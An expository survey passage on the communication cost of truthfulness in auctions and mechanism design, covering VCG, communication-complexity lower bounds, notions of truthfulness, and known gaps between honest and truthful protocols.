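# The communication cost of truthfulness in auctions and other mechanisms

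## Auctions, payments and protocols: the concepts needed

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory about joint decisions that depend on information people hold privately. An auctioneer selling a painting does not know what each bidder would pay for it, and a government considering a new bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each citizen. A mechanism is a set of rules for how people report what they know and how those reports determine a decision and, usually, payments.

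An auction or other mechanism must get enough information from its participants to settle the decision, and must give them a reason to report it honestly. Economists have mostly studied the incentives and let participants describe their preferences in full, while computer scientists have counted the bits that participants must exchange and mostly assumed that everyone follows instructions. Fadel and Segal (2009) combined the two lines of work in *The communication cost of selfishness*. They pointed out that full description soon becomes impractical: a bidder in an auction of 30 different objects has to value 2³⁰ − 1 bundles, which is more than a billion. Short protocols exist for many such decisions, but making them truthful can require more communication, sometimes exponentially more.

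### Values, rules and payments

Each participant has a *type*, the private information that determines how much each outcome is worth to that participant. A *rule* f, which papers in the field also call a "social choice function" or "decision rule", assigns an outcome to each combination of types. "The painting goes to whoever values it most" is a rule. Besides the outcome, a mechanism sets a *payment* pᵢ for each participant i, which may be zero or negative. A participant who gets value vᵢ(a) from outcome a and pays pᵢ has *utility* vᵢ(a) − pᵢ. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, considers this assumption about money fairly reasonable in many settings. *Welfare* is the sum of everyone's values for the outcome. It doesn't include payments, since they only transfer money from one party to another. *Revenue* is the sum of the payments.

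Suppose Alice values a painting at 7 and Bob values it at 4, and the auctioneer wants it to go to the one who values it more. If the winner pays nothing, both will exaggerate. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest Alice wins but gains 7 − 7 = 0, so she would rather bid just above 4 if she knew that was the bid to beat. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid instead. Alice then pays 4 and gains 3. Any other bid above 4 wins at the same price, and any bid below 4 loses her the painting and the gain. Bob loses and gains nothing, and to win he would have to bid above 7 and pay 7 for something he values at 4. Whatever the values, each bidder faces a price set by the other bids, and an honest bid wins exactly when the painting is worth more to the bidder than that price.

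The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea to any set of outcomes. It picks the outcome a with the highest welfare according to the reports, and charges participant i

pᵢ = max over b of Σ vⱼ(b) − Σ vⱼ(a),

where both sums run over every participant j except i. The term with the maximum is the best the others could do if i did not count, and the other sum is what they actually get, so i pays for the loss that i's presence causes them. In the painting auction Bob would have had 4 without Alice and has 0 with her, and Alice pays 4. To see why honesty pays, subtract pᵢ from vᵢ(a): what remains is the welfare of everyone together, minus an amount that i cannot influence. Participant i therefore wants welfare to be as high as possible, and an honest report lets the mechanism find the outcome where it is.

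### Protocol trees and CC(f)

A *protocol* specifies who sends which bit when, and what outcome follows from each sequence of bits. It is a binary tree that the participants follow from the root to a leaf, where the path ends. Each branching point belongs to one participant, whose type determines whether to send a 0 and go left or send a 1 and go right. Each leaf carries an outcome. The length of the longest path is the number of bits sent in the worst case. The *communication complexity* of a rule f, written CC(f), is the smallest worst-case number of bits among all protocols that reach the right outcome for every combination of types when everyone follows instructions.

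Fadel and Segal give an example with one object and two bidders. Alice's value is 1, 2, 3 or 4, while Bob's can be any number from 0 to 5. Alice sends her value in two bits, and Bob replies with one bit naming the winner. This protocol finds the bidder with the higher value in three bits, even though Bob's value might take infinitely many digits to write down. Its tree has seven branching points and eight leaves.

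A protocol that uses c bits has at most 2ᶜ leaves, because each bit can at most double the number of possible endings. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, uses this count to prove that a problem needs many bits. Suppose two participants, Alice and Bob, reach the same leaf with the type pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Then (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) lead there too, because at each branching point the speaker looks only at their own type and the bits so far. The pairs that share a leaf therefore form a "rectangle", a set of Alice's types combined with a set of Bob's in every possible way, and all of them must have the same correct outcome. If f is written as a table with a row for each of Alice's types and a column for each of Bob's, and the table cannot be divided into fewer than t single-outcome rectangles, then 2ᶜ ≥ t, so the protocol needs at least log₂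 t bits.

### Index and Disjointness

To prove that a new auction requires a lot of communication, researchers usually rely on a problem already known to require a lot, instead of counting rectangles from scratch. They show that a protocol that solves the auction with little communication would also give a protocol that solves the known problem with little communication. Two such problems come up often.

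In *Index*, Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a position between 1 and k, and they want the bit at that position. If only Alice may speak and she tosses no coins, she has to send k bits. With k − 1 bits she has only 2ᵏ⁻¹ messages for 2ᵏ strings, so two different strings share a message, and Bob gives the wrong answer for one of them if his position is one where they differ. Roughgarden proves that the number of bits still grows in proportion to k when Alice may toss coins and the protocol may err with some constant probability below one half. If Bob may speak first, they need exponentially fewer bits, because he can send his position in about log₂ k bits and Alice can answer with one. For a string of a million bits, that makes 21 bits instead of a million.

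In *Disjointness*, Alice and Bob each hold a string of k bits and want to know whether some position has a 1 in both. Equivalently, each holds a subset of {1, …, k}, and they want to know whether the subsets overlap. No order of speaking reduces the communication here, as the rectangle argument shows. Suppose Alice holds a set S and Bob holds its complement. There are 2ᵏ such pairs, and none of them overlap. If the pairs for two different sets S and T ended at the same leaf, so would the mixed pairs, S with the complement of T and T with the complement of S. But at least one mixed pair overlaps and needs the opposite answer. So each of the 2ᵏ pairs needs its own leaf, and the protocol needs at least k bits.

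Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that Disjointness still takes a number of bits proportional to k when protocols can toss coins and may err, and Razborov soon found a simpler proof. In the version that *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024) quotes, even a protocol only slightly better than guessing, right with probability ½ + ε, needs communication proportional to εk.

### What "truthful" can mean

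When participants care about the result, a protocol with payments becomes a game, and any of them may send bits that do not match their type. A mechanism is truthful if following the protocol is each participant's best choice. Definitions of truthfulness differ in what they assume about the other participants, as three ways of selling the same painting show. In each, the rule gives the painting to the bidder with the higher value, values lie between 0 and 10, and Alice's value is 7.

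Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids in an auction where the winner pays the loser's bid. Bidding honestly is Alice's best choice whatever Bob bids and whatever his reasons. A protocol is *dominant-strategy truthful* (DSIC, for "dominant-strategy incentive compatible") if following it is each participant's best choice whatever the others do, even if their behaviour fits no type.

Now suppose Alice says her bid aloud before Bob says his, and the payment rule stays the same. As long as Bob bids his true value, Alice does best to bid hers, whatever his value is. But Bob might plan to bid 6.90 if Alice says 7 and 0 if she says anything else. If Alice's value is 7, she gains 0.10 against this plan by bidding honestly and 7 by saying 8. Bob would never follow such a plan under the protocol's instructions, whatever his value. The spoken auction is therefore only *ex-post truthful* (EPIC): following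 the protocol is best whatever the others' types, provided that the others follow it too. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, call strategies like Bob's "bizarre". Fadel and Segal remark that even the simplest mechanisms in which participants speak in turn violate the dominant-strategy condition. The two notions of truthfulness differ only because of moves that no type would make. Nisan shows that removing those moves from the game makes an ex-post truthful mechanism dominant-strategy truthful.

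In the last version, Alice announces a bid w and Bob says only whether his value is higher. If it is, he takes the painting and pays w. If not, Alice takes it and pays w/2. Suppose Alice believes that Bob's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. A bid of w then wins with probability w/10, and her average gain is (w/10)(7 − w/2). This is 2.40 for a bid of 6, 2.45 for a bid of 7 and 2.40 for a bid of 8, so bidding her true value of 7 is best. The price of w/2 is the average of Bob's value when that value lies below w, so on average Alice pays what the second-price auction would have charged her. But if she found out that Bob's value was 4, she would bid 5 and pay 2.50 instead of 3.50, so this auction is not ex-post truthful. It is *Bayesian truthful* (BIC), which means that following the protocol is best on average, given Alice's beliefs about the others' types and provided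 that they follow it.

Every dominant-strategy truthful mechanism is also ex-post truthful, and every ex-post truthful mechanism is Bayesian truthful whatever the beliefs.

A mechanism that uses randomness is *truthful in expectation* if following the protocol maximizes a bidder's expected gain over the mechanism's own coin tosses. Suppose the auctioneer replaces Bob with a random number r between 0 and 10, drawn in secret. Alice gets the painting if her bid exceeds r, and then pays half her bid. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the average is now over the auctioneer's draw, so Alice needs no beliefs about anyone else. If she paid r instead, honesty would be best for every draw. Nisan calls this stronger property truthfulness in the universal sense. The difference matters if bidders dislike risk or can learn something about the draw before they bid.

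### The taxation principle

In the second-price auction, Alice in effect chooses from a price list set by Bob's bid: nothing for 0, or the painting for 4. According to the *taxation principle*, every ex-post truthful mechanism in effect offers each participant such a list, called their *menu*, which is set by the other participants. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces the principle back at least to Hammond (1979) and its name to Guesnerie (1981).

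Nisan states that, with the types of all other participants held fixed, a mechanism is truthful for participant i if and only if two conditions hold. First, i's payment depends on i's type only through the outcome, so each outcome i can bring about has one price. Second, the mechanism selects, from those outcomes, one that maximizes i's value minus the price.

The proof goes as follows. If two types of participant i led to the same outcome at different payments, the type that pays more would imitate the other. If the selected outcome were not the best on the menu, i would report a type that leads to a better one. Conversely, when both conditions hold, a false report can only get i another outcome on the menu at its usual price, which is never an improvement.

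All participants choose from their menus at once and their choices must be compatible, so for some rules no payments make truthfulness possible, however much the participants communicate. Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of awarding an item to the *lowest* bidder. Suppose Bob's value is 4. Alice has to win if her value is 3 and lose if it is 7. Let p be the difference between what she pays when she wins and what she pays when she loses. With value 3 she accepts winning only if p is at most 3, and with value 7 she accepts losing only if p is at least 7, so no p works for both values.

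When a rule has truthful payments, there is little freedom in choosing them. Nisan proves this for the case where each participant's possible types form a connected set, meaning roughly that one can pass gradually from any type to any other. Any two truthful payment schemes for the same rule then differ in participant i's payment by an amount that depends only on the others' types. When the types have gaps between them, as when values must be whole numbers, there is somewhat more freedom in the payments.

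When several items are on sale, a menu lists a price for each bundle. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) gives the VCG menu for two bidders, Alice and Bob. Bob's price for a bundle is Alice's value for all the items minus her value for the items left over. If Alice values an apple at 3, a pear at 4 and the two together at 5, Bob can buy the apple for 5 − 4 = 1, the pear for 5 − 3 = 2, or both for 5. With m items, the menu has 2ᵐ entries. The taxation principle guarantees that this menu exists but, as Dobzinski observes, does not show how the other participants could work it out with little communication.

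### Classes of valuations

A *combinatorial auction* sells several different items to bidders who may care about combinations. Each bidder's type is a valuation v that gives a value to every bundle of items. Researchers usually assume that the empty bundle is worth 0 and that extra items never lower a bundle's value. They also classify valuations by how the items interact.

| Class | Condition | Example |
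|---|---|---|
| Additive | A bundle is worth the sum of its items | Apple 3, pear 4, both 7 |
| Unit-demand | A bundle is worth its best item | Hotel rooms for one night at 80 and 100, both 100 |
| Gross substitutes | Raising some prices never forces the bidder to drop an item whose price stayed the same | Vases worth 5, 4 and 3, with shelf space for two: all three are worth 9 |
| Submodular | An item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it | Three radio masts, covering the north, the south and both; each region covered is worth 1 |
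| XOS | The value is the maximum of several additive valuations | A workshop takes one of two jobs: one earns 1 from the lathe and 1 from the saw, the other earns 1 from the kiln |
| Subadditive | Two bundles together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values | Any one or two of three items are worth 1, all three are worth 2 |
| General | Extra items never hurt | A left shoe 0, a right shoe 0, the pair 10 |

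Additive and unit-demand valuations are both gross substitutes, and from gross substitutes on, each class in the table contains the one above it. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proved this chain, up to subadditive valuations, and showed that each step is strict. The examples in the table also show strictness. If the northern and southern masts cost 0.6 each and the mast that covers both regions costs 1.3, the bidder buys the two small masts and gains 0.8. If the price of the northern mast rises to 0.9, the large mast becomes the better buy and the bidder drops the southern one, even though its price has not changed. The valuation is therefore submodular but not gross substitutes. In the workshop example, the saw adds nothing to the kiln alone but adds 1 to the kiln and the lathe together, which submodularity forbids. In the last example, the three items are worth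 2 together. An additive valuation that gives them a total of 2 must give some pair at least 4/3, which is more than any pair is worth, so this valuation is not a maximum of additive valuations.

Every submodular valuation is also XOS. Each order of adding the items one at a time defines an additive valuation, in which an item is worth the amount it increased the total value when it was added. The maximum of these additive valuations over all orders is the original submodular valuation.

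The class of valuations determines how much a bidder might have to communicate. An additive type takes only m numbers to describe. The number of gross-substitutes valuations is doubly exponential in m, even when all values are whole numbers no larger than m, according to a count by Donald Knuth that Dobzinski cites. A bidder therefore needs exponentially many bits to identify their own. The class also affects incentives, because a bidder can pretend to have any type in the class, so a wider class offers more ways to deviate. Dobzinski notes that mechanisms made for gross-substitutes bidders are no longer truthful when bidders may have richer valuations.

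## How the gap is measured, and why it is at most exponential

Fadel and Segal measure the communication cost of truthfulness by fixing a rule f and comparing the shortest protocol for honest participants with the shortest one for self-interested participants. CC(f) is the number of bits that honest participants need. For self-interested participants, the protocol must also attach a payment for each participant to every leaf of its tree and specify what each participant sees along the way. CC_EPIC(f) is the length of the shortest protocol for f that some choice of payments makes ex-post truthful. CC_BIC(f) is the same for Bayesian truthfulness, and it also depends on what the participants believe about each other. The *overhead*, or "communication cost of selfishness", is CC_EPIC(f) or CC_BIC(f) minus CC(f). Rubinstein and colleagues use CC_DSIC(f) for the dominant-strategy version. A stricter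 notion of truthfulness leaves fewer protocols to choose from, so CC(f) ≤ CC_EPIC(f) ≤ CC_DSIC(f).

*Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2008) divides the two numbers instead of subtracting them. Either comparison makes sense only for rules that have truthful payments.

In the ex-post case, all the overhead comes from payments. Hiding messages from participants would not help, because following the protocol has to be best even for someone who knows everyone else's type. Once truthful payments are chosen, the participants can compute the outcome with one protocol and the payments with others, and the combined protocol is ex-post truthful. So CC_EPIC(f) is the number of bits needed to compute the outcome and the payments together, under the truthful payment scheme that requires the fewest. Finding that scheme can be hard, since the payment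 at one leaf restricts the payments at other leaves. Under Bayesian truthfulness, the overhead comes instead from the need to hide information, as discussed in a later section.

### An auction that needs one more bit

Fadel and Segal's three-bit auction shows that the overhead can be positive. Alice announces her value (1, 2, 3 or 4), and then Bob, whose value lies between 0 and 5, names the winner.

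Two bits would not be enough even for honest participants. Alice should win in each of the four cases where Bob's value is half a unit below hers: (1, 0.5), (2, 1.5), (3, 2.5) and (4, 3.5). If two of these cases shared a leaf, that leaf would also contain the pair with the lower of Alice's two values and the higher of Bob's, where Bob should win. The four cases therefore need four separate leaves, and Bob's wins need at least one more, but a two-bit protocol has at most four. So CC(f) = 3.

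If Bob wins, he pays the value that Alice announced. Alice's payment is harder to set. By the taxation principle, once Bob's value is fixed, her payment can depend only on who wins. If Bob's value is 0, Alice wins whatever she announces, so her payment must be the same at all four leaves where she wins. If Bob's value is 5, she loses whatever she announces, so her payment must be the same at all four leaves where she loses. The only number left to choose is p, the difference between what she pays when she wins and what she pays when she loses.

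Suppose p is at most 2.5. If Alice's value is 3 and Bob's is 3.5, Bob should win, but Alice can announce 4, take the object and gain at least 0.5. Suppose instead that p is more than 2.5. If Alice's value is 2 and Bob's is 1.5, Alice should win, but she would pay more than 2.5 for an object worth 2 to her, so she does better to announce 1 and lose. No value of p prevents both lies, so no payments make this protocol ex-post truthful.

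*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) gives the intuition that Alice will be honest only if her price follows Bob's value, as in a second-price auction, but the protocol never reveals that value.

Fadel and Segal checked all the alternatives and found only one other three-bit protocol for this rule. In it, Alice first says whether her value is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob then says whether he already knows who should win. If he knows, he names the winner. Otherwise, Alice names the winner. The problem with this protocol is Bob's payment. When Alice says "low", Bob can end the protocol by naming either himself or Alice, and the difference between his payments at those two leaves is his price for the object. That price has to be 1 if Alice's value is 1 and 2 if her value is 2, but it can't be both because the leaves are the same in both cases.

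Adding a fourth bit to the original protocol solves the problem. Whenever Alice wins, Bob also says whether his value is above 2. Alice pays 3 if it is and 1 if it isn't, and she pays nothing when she loses. If Bob's value is 2.5 or 3.5, the price is 3, so Alice is willing to win if her value is 4, to lose if it is 1 or 2, and to do either if it is 3. A price of 1 works in the same way when Bob's value is 2 or less. So CC_EPIC(f) = 4. Bob does not have to reveal his exact value, because the price only has to fall on the correct side of each of Alice's possible values.

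This overhead is small, and for some years it was the largest anyone had proved for ex-post truthfulness. Babaioff and colleagues noted in 2008 that the only earlier lower bound was one extra bit. Dobzinski and Ron (2020), in *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, likewise credit Fadel and Segal with a rule for which the truthful protocol takes exactly one more bit.

### Why the overhead is at most exponential

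Fadel and Segal also proved that if honest participants can compute f in c bits, and truthful payments for f exist, then some ex-post truthful protocol needs at most 2ᶜ − 1 bits. They turned the original protocol into a *simultaneous* one, in which nobody sees another's message before sending their own, and then showed how to set payments for it.

In the conversion, each participant reports a complete plan for the original protocol, which lists the bit they would send at each of their branching points if the protocol reached it. Participants may report only plans that some type would follow. Anyone who has all the plans can trace the path from the root to a leaf and read off the outcome, so the new protocol computes the same rule. A tree of depth c has at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ᶜ − 1 branching points. Each belongs to one participant, who reports one bit for it, so the plans total at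 most 2ᶜ − 1 bits, which is the ceiling. Fadel and Segal call this construction "normal-form expansion" in the 2005 version of their paper.

The payments can be built from any payment rule that makes f truthful when everyone reports their full type. Each plan is represented by one type that would follow it. Once everyone has reported a plan, each person pays what they would have paid if the representatives of the reported plans had been the true types.

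Suppose Alice has type a, and let b be the representatives of the others' plans. If she reports her plan honestly, its representative a* may differ from a. But a and a* have the same plan, so they lead to the same outcome against b and, by the taxation principle, the same payment. Alice therefore gets what she would get by reporting a in the full-report mechanism when the others report b. If she reports another plan, she gets what she would get there by reporting that plan's representative. The full-report mechanism is truthful, so she cannot gain by doing this, and the simultaneous protocol is truthful too.

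The protocol is also dominant-strategy truthful, which is slightly stronger than ex-post truthful. Nobody can react to anyone else's message, and every permitted plan belongs to some type, so the others' behavior always matches that of some types. CC_DSIC(f) is therefore also at most 2ᶜ − 1. Fadel and Segal prove the same upper bound for CC_BIC(f) when participants' types are statistically independent.

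In the auction above c is 3, so the upper bound is 7 bits. Alice's three branching points are on the first two levels of the tree, and Bob's four are on the last level, one for each announcement Alice might make. But many of the possible plans are never used. Alice uses only four of her eight plans, one for each value. Bob has 16 possible plans, but no type of Bob would take the object when Alice announces 3 and leave it to her when she announces 1. He needs only five plans, which differ in how high Alice's announcement can be before he lets her have the object. Picking one of four plans takes two bits and picking one of five takes three, so the total falls to 5 bits.

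To see how the payments work, suppose Bob reports that he would take the object if Alice announced 1 or 2, but not if she announced 3 or 4. His value lies between 2 and 3, so 2.5 can represent it. Alice pays 2.5 if she wins, as if Bob had bid 2.5 in a second-price auction. The general method uses one more bit than the four-bit protocol designed for this auction.

The upper bound also holds when there are infinitely many types: if honest participants can compute a rule with finite communication and truthful payments exist, then there is a truthful protocol with finite communication. Babaioff and colleagues use another simple bound when there are finitely many types. If each of n participants has a type of k bits, they can all report their types in full, so nk bits are enough to determine the outcome and the payments.

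How close a rule can come to the exponential ceiling depends partly on how much more communication it needs when the protocol must be simultaneous. The increase can be exponential, as in the Index problem when Bob can no longer speak first. For selling a single object, however, *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication* (Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal, 2011) shows that a simultaneous auction among n bidders can match any auction with several rounds if the messages are longer by a factor of n.

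A conversion that adds a lot of communication does not prove that the overhead is large, since a cleverer truthful protocol might need less. Fadel and Segal found a Bayesian example with an exponential overhead but left the ex-post case open. In December 2020, Rubinstein and colleagues and, independently, Dobzinski and Ron settled that case by finding rules whose ex-post overhead is also exponential.

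### Where the ceiling fails

The exponential upper bound applies to the largest number of bits a protocol might use. It also assumes that participants' values depend only on their own types and, in the Bayesian case, that types are independent. Fadel and Segal show that without these conditions the overhead can grow without limit, even when the protocol for honest participants stays short.

The average number of bits can be much lower than the worst case. Suppose Alice and Bob have values between 0 and 1, each written with k binary digits, and all values are equally likely. In each round both announce their next digit, starting with the first. As soon as the digits differ, the one who announced a 1 has the higher value and gets the object. If the digits never differ, Alice gets it. Each round uses two bits and ends the protocol with probability one half, so the average is below four bits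 however large k is.

Bob's price for the object must lie within 2⁻ᵏ of Alice's value, or he would misreport when his own value was just above or below hers. But the early rounds reveal only the first few digits of her value. Fadel and Segal derive a lower bound by imagining a truthful protocol run twice with the same Alice, once against Bob and once against Charlie in Bob's place. With probability 1/4 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/32, Bob's value is at least 3/4, Charlie's is below 1/4 and Alice's lies in between. Bob then wins and Charlie loses, and the difference between their payments narrows Alice's value down to at most three possibilities.

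Each pair of leaves that the two runs can reach in this event therefore has a probability of at most 3 · 2⁻ᵏ. By Shannon's information theory, reaching leaves this improbable takes at least k − log₂ 3 bits on average. Since the event happens with probability 1/32, the two runs together need more than (k − 2)/32 bits on average, and a single run needs more than (k − 2)/64. The constants are loose, and the bound exceeds four bits only when values have more than 258 digits. But it grows without limit as k increases, and if values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, no truthful protocol has a finite average length.

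Grigorieva, Herings and colleagues (2007) designed an auction along these lines in *The Private Value Single Item Bisection Auction*. It is truthful and charges the winner the second-highest value, so it cannot stop as soon as the winner is known. In the worst case, the overhead for the same sale is small. Babaioff and colleagues prove that two bidders need at least k bits just to find the winner, and that k bits plus a number proportional to log k are enough to find the price as well. The usual case is different because the honest protocol stops early, whereas a truthful one has to continue until it finds a price.

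This auction has no overhead under Bayesian truthfulness, even on average, but other rules do. Fadel and Segal take a rule with an exponential Bayesian overhead and add an outcome that is worth nothing to anyone and almost always applies. If everyone is assumed to be honest, the average communication can then be arbitrarily close to one bit. The remaining cases are rare, but a truthful protocol needs so many bits for them that its average grows without limit.

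The exponential upper bound can also fail when one participant's value depends on what another knows. In Fadel and Segal's example, Alice owns a used car that is worth v dollars to her, where v is a whole number from 1 to 2ᵏ. If Bob is a mechanic, he can repair the car, and it is worth v + 1 to him. Otherwise, it is worth v − 1 to him. Bob should get the car exactly when he is a mechanic, so if he is honest, he can communicate who should get it with one bit.

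If Bob cares about the result, his price has to lie between v − 1 and v + 1. A lower price would tempt him to claim to be a mechanic when he isn't, and a higher one would tempt him to deny it when he is. One price can therefore work for at most three values of v. If Bob pays nothing when Alice keeps the car, the protocol needs at least k − 1 bits to identify the price. For a car worth up to 16,384 dollars, that is 13 bits instead of one. Splitting the price between a charge for getting the car and a reward for not getting it could save at most about half of this. The proof of the exponential upper bound fails here because Alice says nothing in the one-bit protocol, so all her types have the same empty plan and a single type has to represent them all. That would work with ordinary private values, but here Bob's value for the car changes with Alice's type, so a price that is right for the representative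 type is wrong for most others.

In the Bayesian case, correlation between types has a similar effect. Suppose Alice knows a random string of k bits, and the rule is to choose outcome 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and outcome 0 otherwise. Outcome 0 is worth nothing to her, and outcome 1 is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Bob knows one randomly chosen position in the string and the bit there. Alice could name the right outcome with one bit if she were honest, but if she is self-interested she will name the outcome she prefers. The mechanism can keep her honest by making her report the whole string and fining her heavily whenever it contradicts Bob's bit.

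Fadel and Segal argue that any Bayesian truthful protocol for this rule needs at least log₂ k bits. With fewer, Alice has fewer plans than strings, so some strings have to share a plan, and in their argument Bob's bit is then too weak a check. If Alice's and Bob's types were independent, the designer could replace any payment that depends on Bob's type with its average without changing Alice's incentives. Here the average depends on Alice's string, so Bob has to communicate his bit even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

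### A fixed rule or the best available rule

The overhead is defined for computing one rule f exactly. Much of the research on auctions is instead about how good an outcome the participants can reach within a given amount of communication, and whether requiring truthfulness makes that outcome worse. Segal calls this kind of problem, which fixes the number of bits and maximizes an objective, "dual" to the one Fadel and Segal study, which is to reach a fixed goal with as few bits as possible. In the dual problem the designer may choose any rule, so the truthful protocol and the honest one need not compute the same rule.

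The answers can differ even for a single object. Blumrosen and colleagues consider two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and who can each send one bit. In the auction with the highest average welfare, Alice says whether her value is above 1/3 and Bob says whether his is above 2/3. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, she gets the object and pays 1/3. Otherwise Bob gets it, and he pays 2/3 if both said yes and nothing if Alice said no. Average welfare is 35/54, or about 0.648, compared with 0.667 when communication is unlimited and 0.5 when the object goes to a random bidder. Honest answers are dominant strategies, and no other auction with one bit per bidder has higher average welfare even if the bidders are assumed to be honest, so requiring truthfulness does not lower welfare. In Fadel and Segal's auction, however, always finding the bidder with the higher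 value takes one more bit when the bidders are self-interested than when they are honest.

Requiring truthfulness can also lower the welfare that a protocol can guarantee when its length grows only polynomially with the number of items m. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) proved the first such gap, for two bidders with XOS valuations, in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. A polynomial-length protocol can guarantee 3/4 of the best welfare if it need not be truthful. No deterministic truthful mechanism of polynomial length can guarantee more than 179/240, which is 1/240 less.

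A gap of this kind can arise even when no payments are hard to compute. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that many good approximation algorithms, like the rule that gives an item to the lowest bidder, have no payments that make them truthful. For such an algorithm, CC_EPIC(f) does not exist, and the designer has to look for a different rule, which may give lower welfare. Conversely, a rule's enormous overhead may do little harm in practice if another rule with easily computed payments produces nearly the same welfare.

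The two kinds of gap coincide when the goal is to maximize welfare exactly, because the designer then has almost no choice of rule. Dobzinski and Ron construct an auction of identical items in which finding the best allocation takes only k bits, but computing the payments takes a number of bits exponential in k. Truthful mechanisms therefore need far more communication than honest bidders would to reach full welfare, purely because of the payments.

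For larger auctions, researchers know much more about particular mechanisms than about what is impossible. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, reports that the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms of polynomial length lose a factor of about √(m/log m) for submodular, XOS and subadditive bidders, whereas the loss is only a constant factor if bidders are honest. Randomization can make the loss much smaller. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, give a randomized truthful mechanism for XOS bidders that loses a factor proportional to log log m. Nobody has proved that deterministic ex-post truthful mechanisms must lose as much as the known ones do. For dominant-strategy mechanisms, Qiu proves that the loss must grow with m, even for gross-substitutes bidders, for whom an ex-post truthful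 mechanism of polynomial length achieves full welfare.

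## Payments that are exponentially harder to compute than the outcome

For ex-post truthfulness, everyone may hear every message, so a rule's overhead is exactly the communication needed to compute its payments. Computing a payment can require more information than computing the outcome because the payment depends on outcomes the rule did not choose. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the value below which they would have lost.

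Computing that price takes little communication in the worst case. To make payments exponentially harder to compute than the outcome, researchers had to find rules whose outcome depends on a small part of the information in everyone's types, while the payments depend on nearly all of it.

### A gap that grows with the number of participants

Babaioff and colleagues found the first large gap with a rule they call "Not-Too-Far". Each participant either wins or loses. Winning is worth vᵢ to participant i, and losing is worth nothing. Each vᵢ is at least 0, less than 1 and has k binary digits. The participants are arranged in a circle, so each has a next neighbor. Participant i wins if everyone else's value is at least ½ and i's value is at least the next neighbor's value minus ½.

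To find the winners, each participant first sends one bit to say whether their value is at least ½. If all say yes, everyone wins, because a neighbor's value minus ½ is always below ½. If two or more say no, everyone loses. If exactly one says no, the others lose and that participant's result is still undecided. That participant's next neighbor then sends their value in k bits, and the participant replies with one bit to say whether they win. This protocol uses at most n + k + 1 bits.

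Payments take much longer to compute if losers pay nothing. Each winner must then pay the lowest value with which they would still have won. When everyone wins, this is the next neighbor's value minus ½. If three participants have the values 0.625, 0.875 and 0.75, the first pays 0.375, the second pays 0.25 and the third, whose next neighbor is the first, pays 0.125. Anyone who sees the three payments can work out all three values. Each participant has 2ᵏ⁻¹ possible values of ½ or more, so there are 2ⁿ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ different lists of payments, and the protocol needs at least n(k − 1) bits to tell them apart. For ten participants whose values have 1,000 digits, the payments take at least 9,990 bits and the outcome takes at most 1,011. As the values get longer, the ratio approaches n.

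Babaioff and colleagues did not know whether a gap like this survives if losers may pay or receive money. *The communication burden of payment determination*, the 2013 journal version by Babaioff, Blumrosen and Schapira, still assumes that losers pay nothing.

For Not-Too-Far, the gap disappears without this assumption. Truthfulness fixes only the difference between the price of winning and the price of losing. Suppose winners pay nothing, and a participant who loses when everyone else's value is at least ½ receives the next neighbor's value minus ½. The difference between winning and losing is the same as before, so honesty is still best. The mechanism now uses the neighbor's value only when that participant loses, and in that case the neighbor has already sent it, so the short protocol computes these payments with no extra bits. An auctioneer might still insist on the assumption to avoid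 paying people who lose.

Babaioff and colleagues expected a larger gap to be hard to find. They believed the overhead was at most linear in the number of participants whenever each type is a single number or the rule maximizes welfare, and researchers understood little about the remaining rules. Dobzinski and Ron point out that this belief rested on a misreading of Fadel and Segal, whose results for these two cases assume that participants have few enough possible types. Without that restriction, the overhead can be exponential in both cases.

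### A price that encodes Bob's entire type

Rubinstein and colleagues constructed a rule with an exponential gap for just two participants, and their proof allows any payments, positive or negative. Bob holds a string b of L bits, b₁ to b_L, and doesn't care about the outcome, which is a number from 1 to L + 1. Alice's type consists of a position i in the string and one of four ways of valuing outcomes i and i + 1. She values all other outcomes at minus infinity. In the table, ε is 2⁻ᴸ.

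| Alice's type at position i | Value of outcome i | Value of outcome i + 1 | Outcome if bᵢ = 0 | Outcome if bᵢ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low A | ε | 0 | i | i |
| Low B | 0 | ε | i + 1 | i |
| High A | ε | 2ⁱ | i + 1 | i |
| High B | 0 | 2ⁱ + ε | i + 1 | i + 1 |

Honest participants can compute this rule as they solve Index when Bob may speak first, except that here Alice holds the position. She sends her type in about log₂ L + 2 bits, and Bob replies with one bit to say which of the two outcomes applies. For a string of a million bits, the protocol takes 23 bits.

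Let g be Alice's price for outcome i + 1 minus her price for outcome i. If bᵢ = 0, the two low types get different outcomes even though they value them almost equally. Low A must prefer outcome i, so g is at least −ε, and Low B must prefer outcome i + 1, so g is at most ε. If bᵢ = 1, the two high types get different outcomes. High A values outcome i + 1 at 2ⁱ − ε more than outcome i but must prefer outcome i, so g is at least 2ⁱ − ε. High B values outcome i + 1 at 2ⁱ + ε more and must prefer it, so g is at most 2ⁱ + ε. In both cases, g is within ε of bᵢ · 2ⁱ.

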